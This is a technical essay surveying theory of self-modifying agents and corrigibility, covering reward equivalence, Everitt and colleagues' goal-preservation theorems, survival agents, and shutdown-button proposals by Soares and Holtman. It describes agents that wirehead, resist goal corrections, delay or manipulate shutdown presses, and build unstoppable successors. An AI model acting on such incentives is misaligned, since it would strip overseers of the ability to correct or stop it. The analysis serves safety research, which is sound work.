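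An agent that had always considered a fault possible would already have a policy for histories in which failures occur, so comparing the two agents' complete policies would reveal the difference before any failure occurred. Comparing only their present choices, or relying on a world model that leaves out the fault, could hide the difference.

Shaping tolerates any change in the environment's probabilities but not a change in the discount factor. With a potential of −100 at the middle point, the first step to the right gives a reward of −90 and the last gives 102. At a discount factor of 0.9, going right is worth 1.8, the same as with the original rewards. At 0.89 it is worth only 0.78, so the agent goes left, although with the original rewards going right would be worth 1.78. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor or in the environment's probabilities, however small,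 leaves some previously equivalent reward functions as far apart as their measure of distance allows. For the discount factor, the proof assumes that the agent's actions have some effect on what happens next. This is a worst-case result and does not imply that an ordinary edit to a utility function would do so much damage. The part about probabilities also depends on letting the reward vary with the result of an action. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, redistribution alone can change nothing.

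Comparing agents in more environments helps distinguish their utility functions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a single environment can leave a reward function ambiguous even with unlimited feedback, and confirms in 200 random layouts that the ambiguity depends on the layout. In the left-right problem, observing the agents at many failure rates would show the rate at which each one switches, and therefore how much it values going left.

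Equivalence also depends on how agents turn scores into choices. Doubling every score changes nothing for an agent that always takes the best action. But researchers often model people as "Boltzmann-rational", which means that better actions are more likely but not certain, with probabilities that depend exponentially on differences in value. At one setting of this model, the original agent goes right 69% of the time, and doubling its scores raises that to 83%. For such agents, Skalse and colleagues find that only shaping and redistribution leave behaviour unchanged. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar result for agents that get a bonus for keeping their choices varied. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends that result to more general, possibly infinite, sets of states and actions.

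Shaping can affect what an agent does while it is still learning, because it may not yet have found its optimal policy. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as a learner with the original rewards whose starting estimates of how good each action is include the potentials. For a broad range of rules for choosing actions, nobody could tell the two learners apart by watching them, even though their rewards and starting estimates differ.

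### A utility function for every policy

In the most extreme case, the utility function has nothing to do with results. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy π is optimal for a utility function that rewards following π:

$$u^{\pi}(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *h* is the history and *a* is the agent's next action. A constant utility function would also make π optimal, but it would make every other policy optimal too. Under *u*^π, the agent loses a point whenever it departs from π, so π is the only optimal policy. *Unsupervised Behavior Extraction via Random Intent Priors* (2023) proves a similar result for reward functions that depend only on the time step, state and action. Every policy is optimal for some such function, and if the policy is deterministic, the function can be chosen so that no other policy is optimal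 on the states it visits.

If π is "always go right", an agent with this utility function behaves like the original agent while the path works. If the path starts to fail every time, the original agent learns to go left, and the other keeps going right. π could instead be the original agent's complete policy, including its responses to every possible series of failures. The two agents would then do the same thing after every history. But if someone gave both agents a better world model, the original would work out a new policy and the other would keep the old one.

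Even an observer who knows an agent's whole policy cannot infer its goal from behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes a policy as the product of a reward function and a "planner", which turns reward functions into policies. Many different pairs yield the same policy. For example, a planner that maximises a reward function produces the same policy as one that minimises the negative of that function.

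An agent's choices don't fully determine its beliefs either. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) shows that even someone who knew the optimal actions for every reward function on states and actions usually could not work out the probabilities of what happens next. An observer therefore can't recover an expected-utility agent's utilities or its probabilities from its choices alone.

### Whether behaviour is the right test

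The main argument for a behavioural definition is that a utility function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If a rewritten heating controller will run the heater at the same moments in every situation that could arise, the people in the room have no reason to care which scores it uses. (This assumes that nothing outside reads the agent's code and reacts to it, which proofs about agents that trust each other's programs often rule out with a "fairness" assumption.)

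The definition also fits the mathematics of utility. If a utility function represents only preferences between lotteries, its zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale, and don't need to be preserved. The definition also applies to a system whose program contains no explicit utility function.

The main argument against the behavioural criterion is that it makes having a goal too easy. Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) discusses Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour, even that of a creature that just twitches, maximises some utility function. In the comments on Grace's essay, Richard Ngo argued that a purely behavioural notion of maximising utility is no use as a theory of goals, because it applies to every agent. But he conceded that preferences are hard to define without reference to behaviour, and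 said that nobody had given a satisfactory account of the internal features that could define them.

Shah's reply to Grace suggests assuming that the agent cares about something simple. That would exclude most utility functions that reward following a complicated policy, but it would not help with the altered left-right agent, since a reward of 1.5 is about as simple as a reward of 1.

A further objection is that people may use a utility function for something other than the choices on which they compared it. Suppose someone doubles all the heating controller's scores, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. An engineer later adds a penalty of 0.5 points for each minute of heating to save electricity. In the original example, running the heater improved the next minute's expected score by 0.4, so the original controller, if it looks one minute ahead, would now leave the heater off. The doubled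 controller would run it, because its gain of 0.8 exceeds the penalty.

A defender of the behavioural definition can answer many such cases by demanding agreement over a wider range of choices. Skalse and Abate show that even agreement on the ranking of policies in every environment is not quite enough. Suppose only one action gives any reward, 1 if the agent stays where it is and 0.5 if it moves. A second reward function swaps the two amounts. In any one environment, the action's average reward is a fixed positive number under each function, so both rank policies by how often and how early they take the action. The functions differ only in whether they reward staying more than moving, and the agent's policy cannot change how likely the action is to lead to each in any environment.

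If the two agents must also agree on every lottery over courses of events, their utility functions can differ only by positive scaling and shaping, so the utilities they give to whole courses of events differ only by a positive affine transformation. Identical behaviour then means having the same utility function, up to the choice of unit and zero point. Nobody can establish this by watching the agents, because it covers choices that no environment will ever offer.

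## What the main self-modification theorem preserves

Everitt and colleagues prove a goal-preservation theorem for agents that can replace their own policy or utility function at every step. The theorem allows a successor to act differently from the original agent, as long as its actions score as well by the original utility function as the original agent's would have. The result depends on how the agent calculates expected utility. Under one faulty calculation, the agent has an incentive to discard its goal, and under another, it may do so by accident.

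### Replacing a policy or a utility function

In the policy-modification model, every action has two parts:

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\; p_{t+1})$$

The first part, *ǎₜ*, acts on the world, for example by running a heater. The second part is the name of the policy that will choose the next action. To stay unchanged, an agent names its current policy again at every step. If only one name is available, the agent cannot modify itself, and the model reduces to the standard one.

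The model uses names because actions cannot contain every policy. A policy assigns an action to each possible history, and there are always more such assignments than histories. There are at least as many histories as actions, so there are more policies than actions, and some policies have no name. If the names are program texts, the policies without names are the ones that no program computes.

In the utility-modification model, the second part of the action is the agent's next utility function, which gives each step a score from 0 to 1. The agent's next policy is optimal for this function. Every policy is optimal for some utility function, so an agent can bring about any change of policy by changing its utility function, just as it could by choosing the policy directly.

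Both models let the agent make any modification at any time, without penalty. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate this ability, because a proof that such an agent does no harm by modifying itself also applies to agents with less ability to modify themselves.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's utility functions and beliefs do not depend on self-modification. Utility depends only on world actions and percepts, so the agent neither gains nor loses utility for the act of rewriting itself. A designer could instead add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, but it would be hard to exempt useful changes, and the theorem shows that a suitable agent doesn't need a penalty. The agent also believes that the probability of the next percept is the same whichever policy it has just adopted, if its world actions are the same. This is reasonable if the environment has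 no access to the agent's internals.

### Three ways to value a switch

An agent that is considering a new goal has to predict the future and score it. It can score future steps with its present utility function or with the one it will have by then. It can also predict its future actions in two ways, by assuming that the policy it is now evaluating will choose them all, or by taking account of whatever policy it will have switched to. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions that combine these options differently:

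$$Q^{\text{he}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\text{he},\,\pi}(h')\,\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{ig}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t(h') + \gamma V^{\text{ig},\,\pi}(h')\,\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{re}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t(h') + \gamma V^{\text{re},\,\pi_{t+1}}(h')\,\right]$$

*Q* is the expected utility of an action, including the modification that comes with it, and *h′* is the history one step longer. The superscript on *V* is the policy the agent expects will choose its later actions. A hedonistic agent (he) scores each step with the utility function it will have after that step's modification. An ignorant agent (ig) uses its present utility function but ignores the modification when it forecasts its own behaviour. A realistic agent (re) uses its present utility function and forecasts what its modified successor will do.

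Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and an agent gets a utility of 0.6 per step from working and 0 from idling. Working forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The agent can also adopt a utility function that gives every step a score of 1. A successor with that function has no reason to prefer one action to another, so suppose it idles forever. The agent compares keeping its current utility function with switching to the new one, and it works now in both cases.

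| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.6 |

By the original utility function, switching really yields 0.6, whichever agent does it. Only the realistic agent gets this right.

Theorem 14 generalises the first row. For a hedonistic agent, always choosing the utility function that scores everything as 1 is optimal after any history, because it achieves the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). A version of the theorem also holds for hedonistic agents that correctly predict what their successors will do, since those successors will give even idling the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in its text interface and uses it to enter a command that sets its utility function to a constant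 1. After that, the agent might not care whether anyone switches it off. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep receiving its scores, and could be hard to stop.

Under Theorem 15, an ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in the modification they make after some history. The agent is therefore indifferent between keeping its policy and replacing it with a terrible one, and it may damage its own computer without expecting any loss. Designers are likely to build such an agent if they assume that its actions can only affect the outside world. An agent whose world model fully describes self-modification is still ignorant, and therefore still indifferent, if its value function doesn't use that description.

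### Why each successor acts optimally

Theorem 16 concerns a realistic agent whose first policy, π₁, is optimal. Let π*ₜ* be the policy it has at a later step *t*, after any number of modifications, and let *h* be the history so far. Then, whatever percepts the agent has received,

$$Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h,\,\pi_t(h)\big) = Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h,\,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

The subscript 1 refers to the original utility function, so the present policy's action is worth exactly as much under that function as the action the first policy would have chosen.

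Everitt and colleagues admit that a realistic agent does well by its original utility function almost by definition, because its value function measures that. The theorem also shows that every successor chooses well by the original function, even though the successor might have a different utility function and the original agent no longer makes the choices.

The proof is by induction. The first policy, π₁, acts optimally by assumption. Suppose that the policy at step *t* acts optimally by the original utility function, but its action appoints a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept. The agent could have taken the same world action and appointed π₁ instead. π₁ does better after that percept and at least as well after every other. Every percept has nonzero probability under the model, so appointing π₁ has a higher expected utility. This contradicts the assumption that the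 action at step *t* was optimal. The successor must therefore act optimally after every percept, and the same argument applies to the successor it appoints.

In the example, suppose a light will turn green with probability 0.99 or red with probability 0.01 before the next step. A proposed successor would work forever after green and idle forever after red. Appointing it is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 6 = 5.946, and keeping the present policy is worth 6, so the realistic agent refuses. If the light were certain to turn green, both options would be worth 6 and the agent might accept. The argument also assumes that beliefs and utilities do not depend on modifications. Otherwise, appointing the successor could itself change the percepts or the scores, and the comparison would fail.

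An appendix to the paper explains why a realistic agent can never gain from a modification. Any chain of successors determines which world action is taken after each sequence of world actions and percepts. This mapping is an ordinary policy, with no modifications in it, and its ordinary value equals the realistic value of the whole chain. An agent that follows the best ordinary policy and always reappoints itself therefore does as well as any chain could. Everitt and colleagues use this correspondence to prove that an optimal policy exists even when there are infinitely many names. If the optimal policy has no name, they show how to add one.

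Self-improvement therefore has no value in this model. The agent already finds the best action at every step, and thinking takes no time or resources, so it gains nothing from a faster or cleverer successor. The model thus leaves out most of the reasons a real system might have for rewriting itself.

### What can still change

Theorem 16 shows that two values are equal on the histories the agent actually produces, so the agent acts optimally under its original utility function. This holds only on those histories, and much else about the agent can still change.

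The successor need not do what the original agent would have done. If the original utility function assigns 0.6 a step to each of two kinds of work, the successor may do one kind where the original agent would have done the other. People nearby might still care which kind it does, if one is much noisier and the designers forgot to include noise in the utility function.

Behaviour off the path can change even more. A successor might work as long as it has always worked, but idle forever if its history contains a single idle step. Appointing this successor is worth 6 because it will never choose to idle, so a realistic agent might appoint it. Everitt and colleagues point out that later policies may act badly on histories that should be unreachable, and that this should never affect the agent's actual actions. That is true within the model, where only the agent's policy determines its actions.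 But a power cut might stop a real machine for one step and leave an idle step in its log, and the successor would then never work again.

The utility function can change too. A realistic agent could halve all its scores, which would not affect its choices. It could even adopt the function that scores everything as 1, provided that its successor, though indifferent, happened to keep working and to appoint successors that did the same. This is also worth 6 by the original function. When Everitt and colleagues conclude that all optimal policies are "essentially" non-modifying, they mean that any changes, however large, are harmless by the original utility function.

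Two of the three ways of preserving a utility function, unchanged code and preserved referent, cannot be stated in this model. A utility function here is a mathematical function without a program text, so there is no utility code to keep the same. (A policy's name may be a program, but the theorem allows the agent to change names as well.) The agent cannot modify its belief ρ and the set of possible percepts is fixed, so no change of world model could give the utility function a different referent. Utility functions score sequences of actions and percepts, and the model contains no objects, such as a chessboard or a room, for them to refer to. For the same reason, the theorem does not rule out the agent tampering with its own percepts.

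The model can express behavioural equivalence, but Theorem 16 does not prove it, because the successor may choose differently when two actions have the same value.

### Hibbard's theorem

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proved an earlier version in 2012. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) restates it with three assumptions: the environment interacts with the agent only through actions and observations, the agent has enough computing power to calculate its values exactly, and it changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better. Under these assumptions, the agent never modifies itself. If another policy were strictly better at some point, it would also be better after some later observation, but the original agent already makes the best available choice there, including its choice of successor.

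Hibbard's theorem depends heavily on the requirement that an agent modify itself only for a strict improvement. Hibbard defends this by asking why an agent should bother to modify itself for no gain, and cites Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as a precedent. But Everitt and colleagues observe that, with this requirement, the result also holds for ignorant agents. In the example, the ignorant agent gives both options a value of 6, so a rule against changing in a tie would make it keep its goal. Without the rule, it might switch and lose 5.4. An agent could therefore satisfy Hibbard's theorem without understanding anything about the effects of self-modification.

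Without that rule for ties, Hibbard's theorem shows only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. Theorem 16 requires the agent to be realistic, but it covers every optimal policy, however it settles ties, and allows modifications that lose no utility as measured by the original utility function. Theorem 16 is more useful for safety because a designer usually can't choose which of several optimal policies an agent will end up with.

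Hibbard also explains why he treats improvements to the world model as part of the agent's definition and not as actions it chooses to raise expected utility. An agent can judge a new utility function by using its current world model to predict the consequences, but it can't judge a more accurate world model that way, because the prediction would come from the less accurate one. It has to test both models against its past observations. This division is sensible, but it means a theorem about chosen modifications does not cover how a better world model affects the goal.

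### An environment that can read the agent's code

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, studied a similar self-modifying agent, but let the environment read the agent's code. They used this to set a test called the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an agent that can get a larger reward than it could any other way, but only if it makes itself unable to take any further action except some default one.

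Suppose that the environment pays 1 a step, forever, to any agent that has replaced itself with a program that always does the same thing. If the agent's utility function is the reward it receives, working for one more step and then accepting is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6, while refusing is worth 6. A realistic agent therefore accepts, and its original utility function endorses the choice, although its successor pursues no goal at all. As noted on LessWrong, an agent that mistakenly believed it had received such an offer would do very badly. Everitt and colleagues exclude such offers by assuming that percepts do not depend on modifications. Without that assumption, an agent can act optimally under its original utility function and still completely lose its ability to pursue anything.

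*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper by Ring and Orseau, lets the environment rewrite the agent's code as well as read it. The paper defines a "survival agent" whose only goal is to keep its code identical to the original, scoring 1 at each step when it is and 0 otherwise. Ring and Orseau argue that such an agent will stop exploring in some environments. For example, once the agent considers it likely enough that an action will cause the environment to delete its code for one step and then restore it, it will never take that action again. It will therefore never find out if it was wrong or if the environment has changed.

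They also argue that an agent that wants reward, and can feed itself the maximum reward, can come to behave exactly like the survival agent. Their argument covers a simple case in which the agent could become only one other program, a simpleton that gets no reward, so the agent receives full reward exactly when it keeps its code. An agent may therefore guard its code most carefully after it has stopped pursuing the task the code was written for.

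### Agents that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 requires perfect optimisation. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) use the policy-modification model to study slightly imperfect agents. They consider imperfect choices, an inaccurate utility function, inaccurate beliefs and a discount factor that is too low. For each, they work out the most the agent can lose from a later step *t* onwards, compared with the best it could do from there.

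An agent with imperfect choices is an "ε-optimiser", which means that the option it chooses is worth at most ε less than the best one. If such an agent can modify itself, its average loss from step *t* on can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The first term comes from discounting, and the second is the most that any agent could have earned. A loss of δ from step *t* on counts for only γ^(*t*−1)δ when the agent makes its first choice, so if that choice can be ε short of the best, δ can be as large as ε/γ^(*t*−1). This limit grows by 11% a step with a discount factor of 0.9 and doubles every step with 0.5.

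In the working example, let ε be 0.1. Each policy in a chain works for one step and appoints the next, until the fortieth, which idles forever. From step 40 on, the agent earns nothing, a loss of 6 when valued at that step. Valued at the start, that loss is only 0.9³⁹ × 6, or about 0.099, so the chain falls within the agent's tolerance. Tětek and colleagues use a chain like this to prove that their limit is nearly exact.

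An agent that could not modify itself would not face this risk. If its planning were accurate to within 0.1 after every history, it would never be more than 0.1 short of the best, at step 40 or any other step. Self-modification removes this protection because the first planner's accuracy limits only its own choice. That choice may be a successor that plans much worse, as long as the resulting loss comes late enough or is unlikely enough.

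A red light is unlikely, so appointing the successor that idles after one lowers expected utility by only 0.054. An agent with a tolerance of 0.1 might appoint it, but if the light turns red, the agent loses all utility from the next step on. This is why Tětek and colleagues state their limit as an average over percepts.

Setting ε to 0 makes the permitted loss 0 at every step, which recovers Theorem 16 with a shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues say that the equality holds only with probability 1, and that counterexamples to the stronger statement that it always holds are easy to find. Such a counterexample needs a percept that the agent gives probability 0, such as a red light it believes impossible. Everitt and colleagues give every percept a positive probability, so their stronger statement is correct in their model.

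An agent that has inaccurate knowledge but chooses perfectly does not get worse over time. The table gives the limits for all four imperfections, with examples for agents whose discount factor is 0.9. Such an agent can earn at most 10, or 100 if the correct discount factor is 0.99.

| Imperfection | Most the agent can lose from step *t* on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε short of the best | ε/γ^(*t*−1), but no more than 1/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.1: 0.1 at step 1, about 1 at step 23, all 10 from step 45 |
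| Utility function wrong by up to ε a step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 0.2 at any step |
| Probabilities of the next percept wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.01: 1.65 at any step |
| Discount factor too low | A fixed amount that depends on both factors | Correct factor 0.99: about 87 at any step |

The factor of 2 for the utility function is there because the agent can both overrate a bad option by ε and underrate a good one by ε. Wrong beliefs cause larger losses, since small errors accumulate as the agent looks further ahead. With an error of 1% a step, the forecast for ten steps ahead can be wrong by almost 10%. But the agent's losses don't accumulate as it gets older. A perfect optimiser with inaccurate knowledge is still a realistic agent relative to that knowledge, so Theorem 16 applies to it. Its successors keep choosing optimally by its original utility function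 and beliefs, so they inherit its errors without adding to them.

A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large. Suppose an agent must choose between earning 1 per step for seven steps and then nothing, and earning nothing for seven steps and then 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the agent chooses the first. With the correct factor of 0.99, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2.

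The limits for inaccurate knowledge also require the error to be small after every possible history, including strange ones that a powerful optimiser might bring about. The heating controller that scored every temperature above 60 degrees as perfect was right about all ordinary temperatures, but its errors above 60 were so large that the limit would be useless.

How much the exponential result matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its designers really care less about later steps, the loss is never worth more than ε to them at the start. Tětek and colleagues think designers are more likely to discount for convenience, perhaps because long-term planning takes too much computation, while still caring how the agent performs later. In that case the result is a serious problem.

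It is also a worst case, since the model allows an ε-optimiser to choose the most damaging successor within its tolerance but doesn't make that choice likely. Tětek and colleagues argue that even a much slower decline would be worrying, and leave open how fast agents with random errors would deteriorate. An agent that knew about its own errors might be more reluctant to modify itself, but in their model its thinking about those errors would be subject to the same ε.

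Real self-modifying systems choose imperfectly. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which the scores used to accept updates could rise while externally measured correctness fell.

### When the goal ought to change

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original utility function and assume that this function expresses what the designers want. If it doesn't, Theorem 16 becomes a drawback. Suppose a controller aims for 20 degrees and the occupants realise they should have asked for 22. A successor that holds the room at 22 loses two points every minute under the controller's current utility function, so a realistic controller has a reason to prevent the correction. An ignorant controller would have no such reason, because its forecast leaves out the change in its own policy.

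The same problem affects exploration. An agent that always does what currently looks best may never discover that its world model is wrong, so designers often make it try other actions now and then. The agent usually estimates that these trials lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove the part of its program that makes it explore.

The controller may also stop itself from learning what people want. Suppose it starts with a target of 20 and contains a routine that replaces its utility function whenever the occupants state a new preference. Until they state one, the controller judges by the old target and rates the routine as harmful. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent with this design will have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

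The difficulty comes from building learning as a series of replacements. Hibbard discusses a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which an agent has a set of candidate utility functions and gives each a probability that depends on the history. The agent maximises the average of their scores, weighted by those probabilities:

$$u'(h) = \sum_{u} P(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

As Hibbard observes, *u′* is a single utility function that never changes. When the occupants ask for 22 degrees, the history gets longer and the weights shift, but the function from histories to scores stays the same. An agent with this function can learn without modifying itself, and Theorem 16 gives it no reason to stop learning.

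However, the agent can influence the history that determines the weights. Hibbard finds a similar danger in agents that keep updating their utility function to match people's current values, since they have an incentive to change people to get higher scores. The controller might score higher by persuading the occupants to ask for whatever temperature is easiest to maintain.

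## A safety proof that requires the reward function to stay exactly the same

An agent that protects its utility function will resist changes even from its designers, like the controller that resists a change of target from 20 degrees to 22. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its designers' corrections despite its incentive to resist them. A corrigible agent still has to preserve the part of its goal that makes it accept correction, and pass that part on to its successors. The most detailed proof that an agent can do this assumes that the agent's reward function never changes.

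### The successor problem

Soares and colleagues study the simplest correction, a button that shuts the agent down. The programmers have a normal utility function, *U_N*, and a second one, *U_S*, that rewards shutting down safely. They want to combine the two into a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
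3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It has an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises *U_N*.

Switching from *U_N* to *U_S* at the press is not enough. If normal operation is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 10, the agent will pay to prevent the press, and if the values are the other way round, it will pay to cause it. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a version of "utility indifference", a technique due to their co-author Stuart Armstrong. If someone presses the button, the agent gets *U_S* plus a compensation that depends on its earlier action *a*:

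$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

The expected total is now the same with or without a press, so the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

Unfortunately, the compensation also covers any damage the agent does to its own shutdown. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery. Software that stops the machines on command is worth 99 by *U_N*, and 50 by *U_S* if the button is pressed. Software that ignores the command takes less time to write, so it is worth 100 by *U_N*, but −1,000 by *U_S*. After the button is pressed, the safe software yields 50 + (99 − 50) = 99 and the unsafe software yields −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100, so the agent writes the unsafe software. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will do this however small the gain by *U_N* and however large the harm by *U_S*.

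They trace this to a tension between the last two conditions. An agent that acts exactly like a *U_N*-maximiser until the button is pressed will not give up any *U_N* to keep its successors obedient. The formula also rewards the agent for arranging to have the button pressed when a gamble goes badly. Suppose the agent gets 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching a coin toss is worth 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, "no press" implies heads, and the calculated value rises to 10.

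### A car factory with a stop button

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, claims to solve the successor problem and tests the solution on a simulated agent that runs a car factory. At each time step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars. Each petrol car gives a reward of 2, and each electric car gives 1. The public gradually turns against petrol cars, and at the end of step 6 people press a button, after which each new petrol car gives −2.

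The agent can also build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying, which makes the button press happen earlier or later. In most of the simulations, one step of lobbying moves the press by 0.6 steps and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent predicts all consequences perfectly. Without any correction, it obeys the button but lobbies to delay the press, and if its lobbying is powerful enough, the people never press the button.

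Designers could remove this incentive by adjusting the rewards. If an electric car is worth 2 after the press, the agent stops lobbying. At 1.5 it lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. But designers would have to find the right figure before starting the agent. Following Armstrong, Holtman instead has the agent calculate the compensation itself when the press comes.

Holtman's main change is to put the reward function inside the world. A world state is a pair *rx*, where *r* is the reward function that the agent has at that moment and *x* is everything else. An action *a* leads to a next state *sy* with probability *p*(*rx*, *a*, *sy*), and *s* may differ from *r*. The agent chooses the action that maximises

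$$\sum_{sy} p(rx, a, sy)\,\big(r(rx, sy) + \gamma V(r, sy)\big)$$

*V*(*r*, *sy*) is the value, as scored by *r*, of a future in which the agent acts on *s*. This makes the agent realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense. In the more usual model, which Holtman calls "Platonic", the reward function is outside the world and nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman attributes part of the 2015 negative result to that model.

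The complete reward function *R* has three parts:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_N & \text{before the press} \\ R_S + f_c & \text{in the first step after the press} \\ R_S & \text{from then on} \end{cases}$$

*R_N* and *R_S* contain the car rewards before and after the press, and the correction term is

$$f_c(rx) = V(R_N,\, R_N x) - V(R_S,\, R_S x)$$

The first value is what an agent with *R_N* would earn from this point, and the second is what an agent with *R_S* would earn. If the factory ran forever, ten petrol cars a step would be worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 by *R_N*, and ten electric cars a step would be worth 100 by *R_S*. The correction is therefore 100. After a press, the agent gets the 100 from electric cars plus the correction, for a total of 200, the same as without the press. Lobbying loses the agent a car and gains it nothing, and in the simulations the agent stops doing it.

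Because the agent is indifferent to the button, it invests as if no one would ever press it. In one run, it stops production at step 6 to build a faster petrol line, which it never uses because the people press the button immediately afterwards. A small side benefit can also lead the agent to press or disable the button itself. If pressing or disabling it reduces that step's output by 1%, the agent leaves it alone, but if this raises output by 1%, the agent does one or the other. Holtman therefore recommends building the button so that interfering with it always uses up substantial resources.

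### Which changes the agent refuses

Holtman tests how strictly the agent protects *R* by giving it a new option at step 3. It can build its ten petrol cars as usual, or build the same ten cars and also change one number in its reward function. In one set of runs, the number is the reward for an electric car in *R_N*, originally 1. In another, it is the reward for a petrol car in *R_S*, originally −2.

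| New value | Electric car before the press | Petrol car after the press |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| 1.0 | Indifferent (no change) | Refuses |
| 1.5 | Indifferent | Refuses |
| 2.0 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 2.5 and 3.0 | Refuses | Not tested |

Before the press, the original reward function assigns a petrol car a value of 2. A successor that values an electric car at less than 2 still builds petrol cars, so it scores just as well under the original function. If it valued an electric car at 2.5, it would build electric cars and score 10 a step under the original function instead of 20. The agent therefore protects its reward function only up to equivalence.

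The refusal at exactly 2.0 depends on how the simulator handles ties. A successor that values both cars at 2 might build either, and the simulator scores it by the worst of its tied choices. An agent that expected its successor to keep choosing petrol would have been indifferent here too.

As in the left-right problem, this equivalence can end when circumstances change. If a better assembly line could make 15 electric cars per step, a successor that values electric cars at 1.5 would switch to them (22.5 against 20), but the original agent would not (15 against 20). Holtman's agent would foresee the new line and refuse the change, but an agent with a less accurate world model might not.

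An agent that is indifferent to the button should still protect *R_S*, because the correction term subtracts what an agent with the original *R_S* would earn, whatever reward function the successor has. Suppose the successor values petrol cars at 1.5 after the press, and so builds them. The original *R_S* scores them at −20 a step, or −200 in all. The correction is still 100, so the total is −100, compared with 200 for an unaltered agent. As long as a press has some chance of happening, the agent has a reason to refuse the alteration. In the 2015 version, the compensation would have risen to cover the loss.

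This protection does not extend to other machines. Suppose the agent can build a second petrol line with its own controller, and a controller that can't be stopped costs the same as one that can. An unstoppable line is part of *x*, so the imagined agent with *R_S* would have it too. The line lowers that agent's earnings by 200, and the correction rises by 200 to match. Holtman's simulated agent is indifferent between the two controllers, which is the same problem as in 2015.

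Holtman deals with this by adding a penalty of 10,000 to *R_N* whenever an agent with *R_S*, placed in the current state, would earn less than a set minimum. The agent then builds the stoppable line. But *R_S* counts only complete cars, so the penalty doesn't deter the agent from building an unstoppable factory that makes petrol engines. For such cases, Holtman expects that an advanced agent will have an incentive to keep control of its sub-agents because it may need them for something else later. That is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof. Holtman's claim to satisfy all five conditions therefore rests on proof for the first and last, and on arguments about incentives and physical design for the others.

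### How the proof keeps the function fixed

The proof has to cover the agent's whole future, and an agent that may drift from one equivalent reward function to another is hard to follow. Holtman rules out the drift by definition. An action "does not touch the utility" in a situation *x* if it is certain to leave the reward function as it was:

$$a \in \mathit{dntu}(x) \iff \big(p(rx, a, sy) > 0 \Rightarrow s = r\big) \text{ for all } r,\, s,\, y$$

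An action qualifies only if it also blocks any outside process that might change the function. Holtman then defines an agent that breaks ties between highest-value actions by choosing one in *dntu*(*x*), if there is one. If there are several, it uses a fixed rule, such as the shortest command first. This agent always declines the change to 1.5.

The proof makes three assumptions about this agent and its world:

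- C1: whether the agent has *R*, *R_N* or *R_S*, the action it chooses is always in *dntu*(*x*).
- C2: the scores that these functions give do not depend on which of the three the agent has.
- C3: the rest of the world responds to an action in the same way whichever of the three the agent has.

The first step is to simplify the agent's calculation. The full sum runs over every next state *sy*, including those with a changed reward function. Holtman drops all terms in which *s* differs from *r*, which leaves

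$$\sum_{y} p(rx, a, ry)\,\big(r(rx, ry) + \gamma V(r, ry)\big)$$

C1 gives the dropped terms a probability of zero for the action the agent chooses, so that action's sum is unchanged. The step needs a little more care than Holtman takes with the actions the agent rejects. Suppose the best action keeps the function and is worth −5, and another is certain to change it and is worth −50. Dropping the changed terms leaves the second action with an empty sum, which is 0, so it now appears to be the best. Comparing only actions in *dntu*(*x*) fixes this, because none of their terms disappear and C1 guarantees that the agent's choice is among them.

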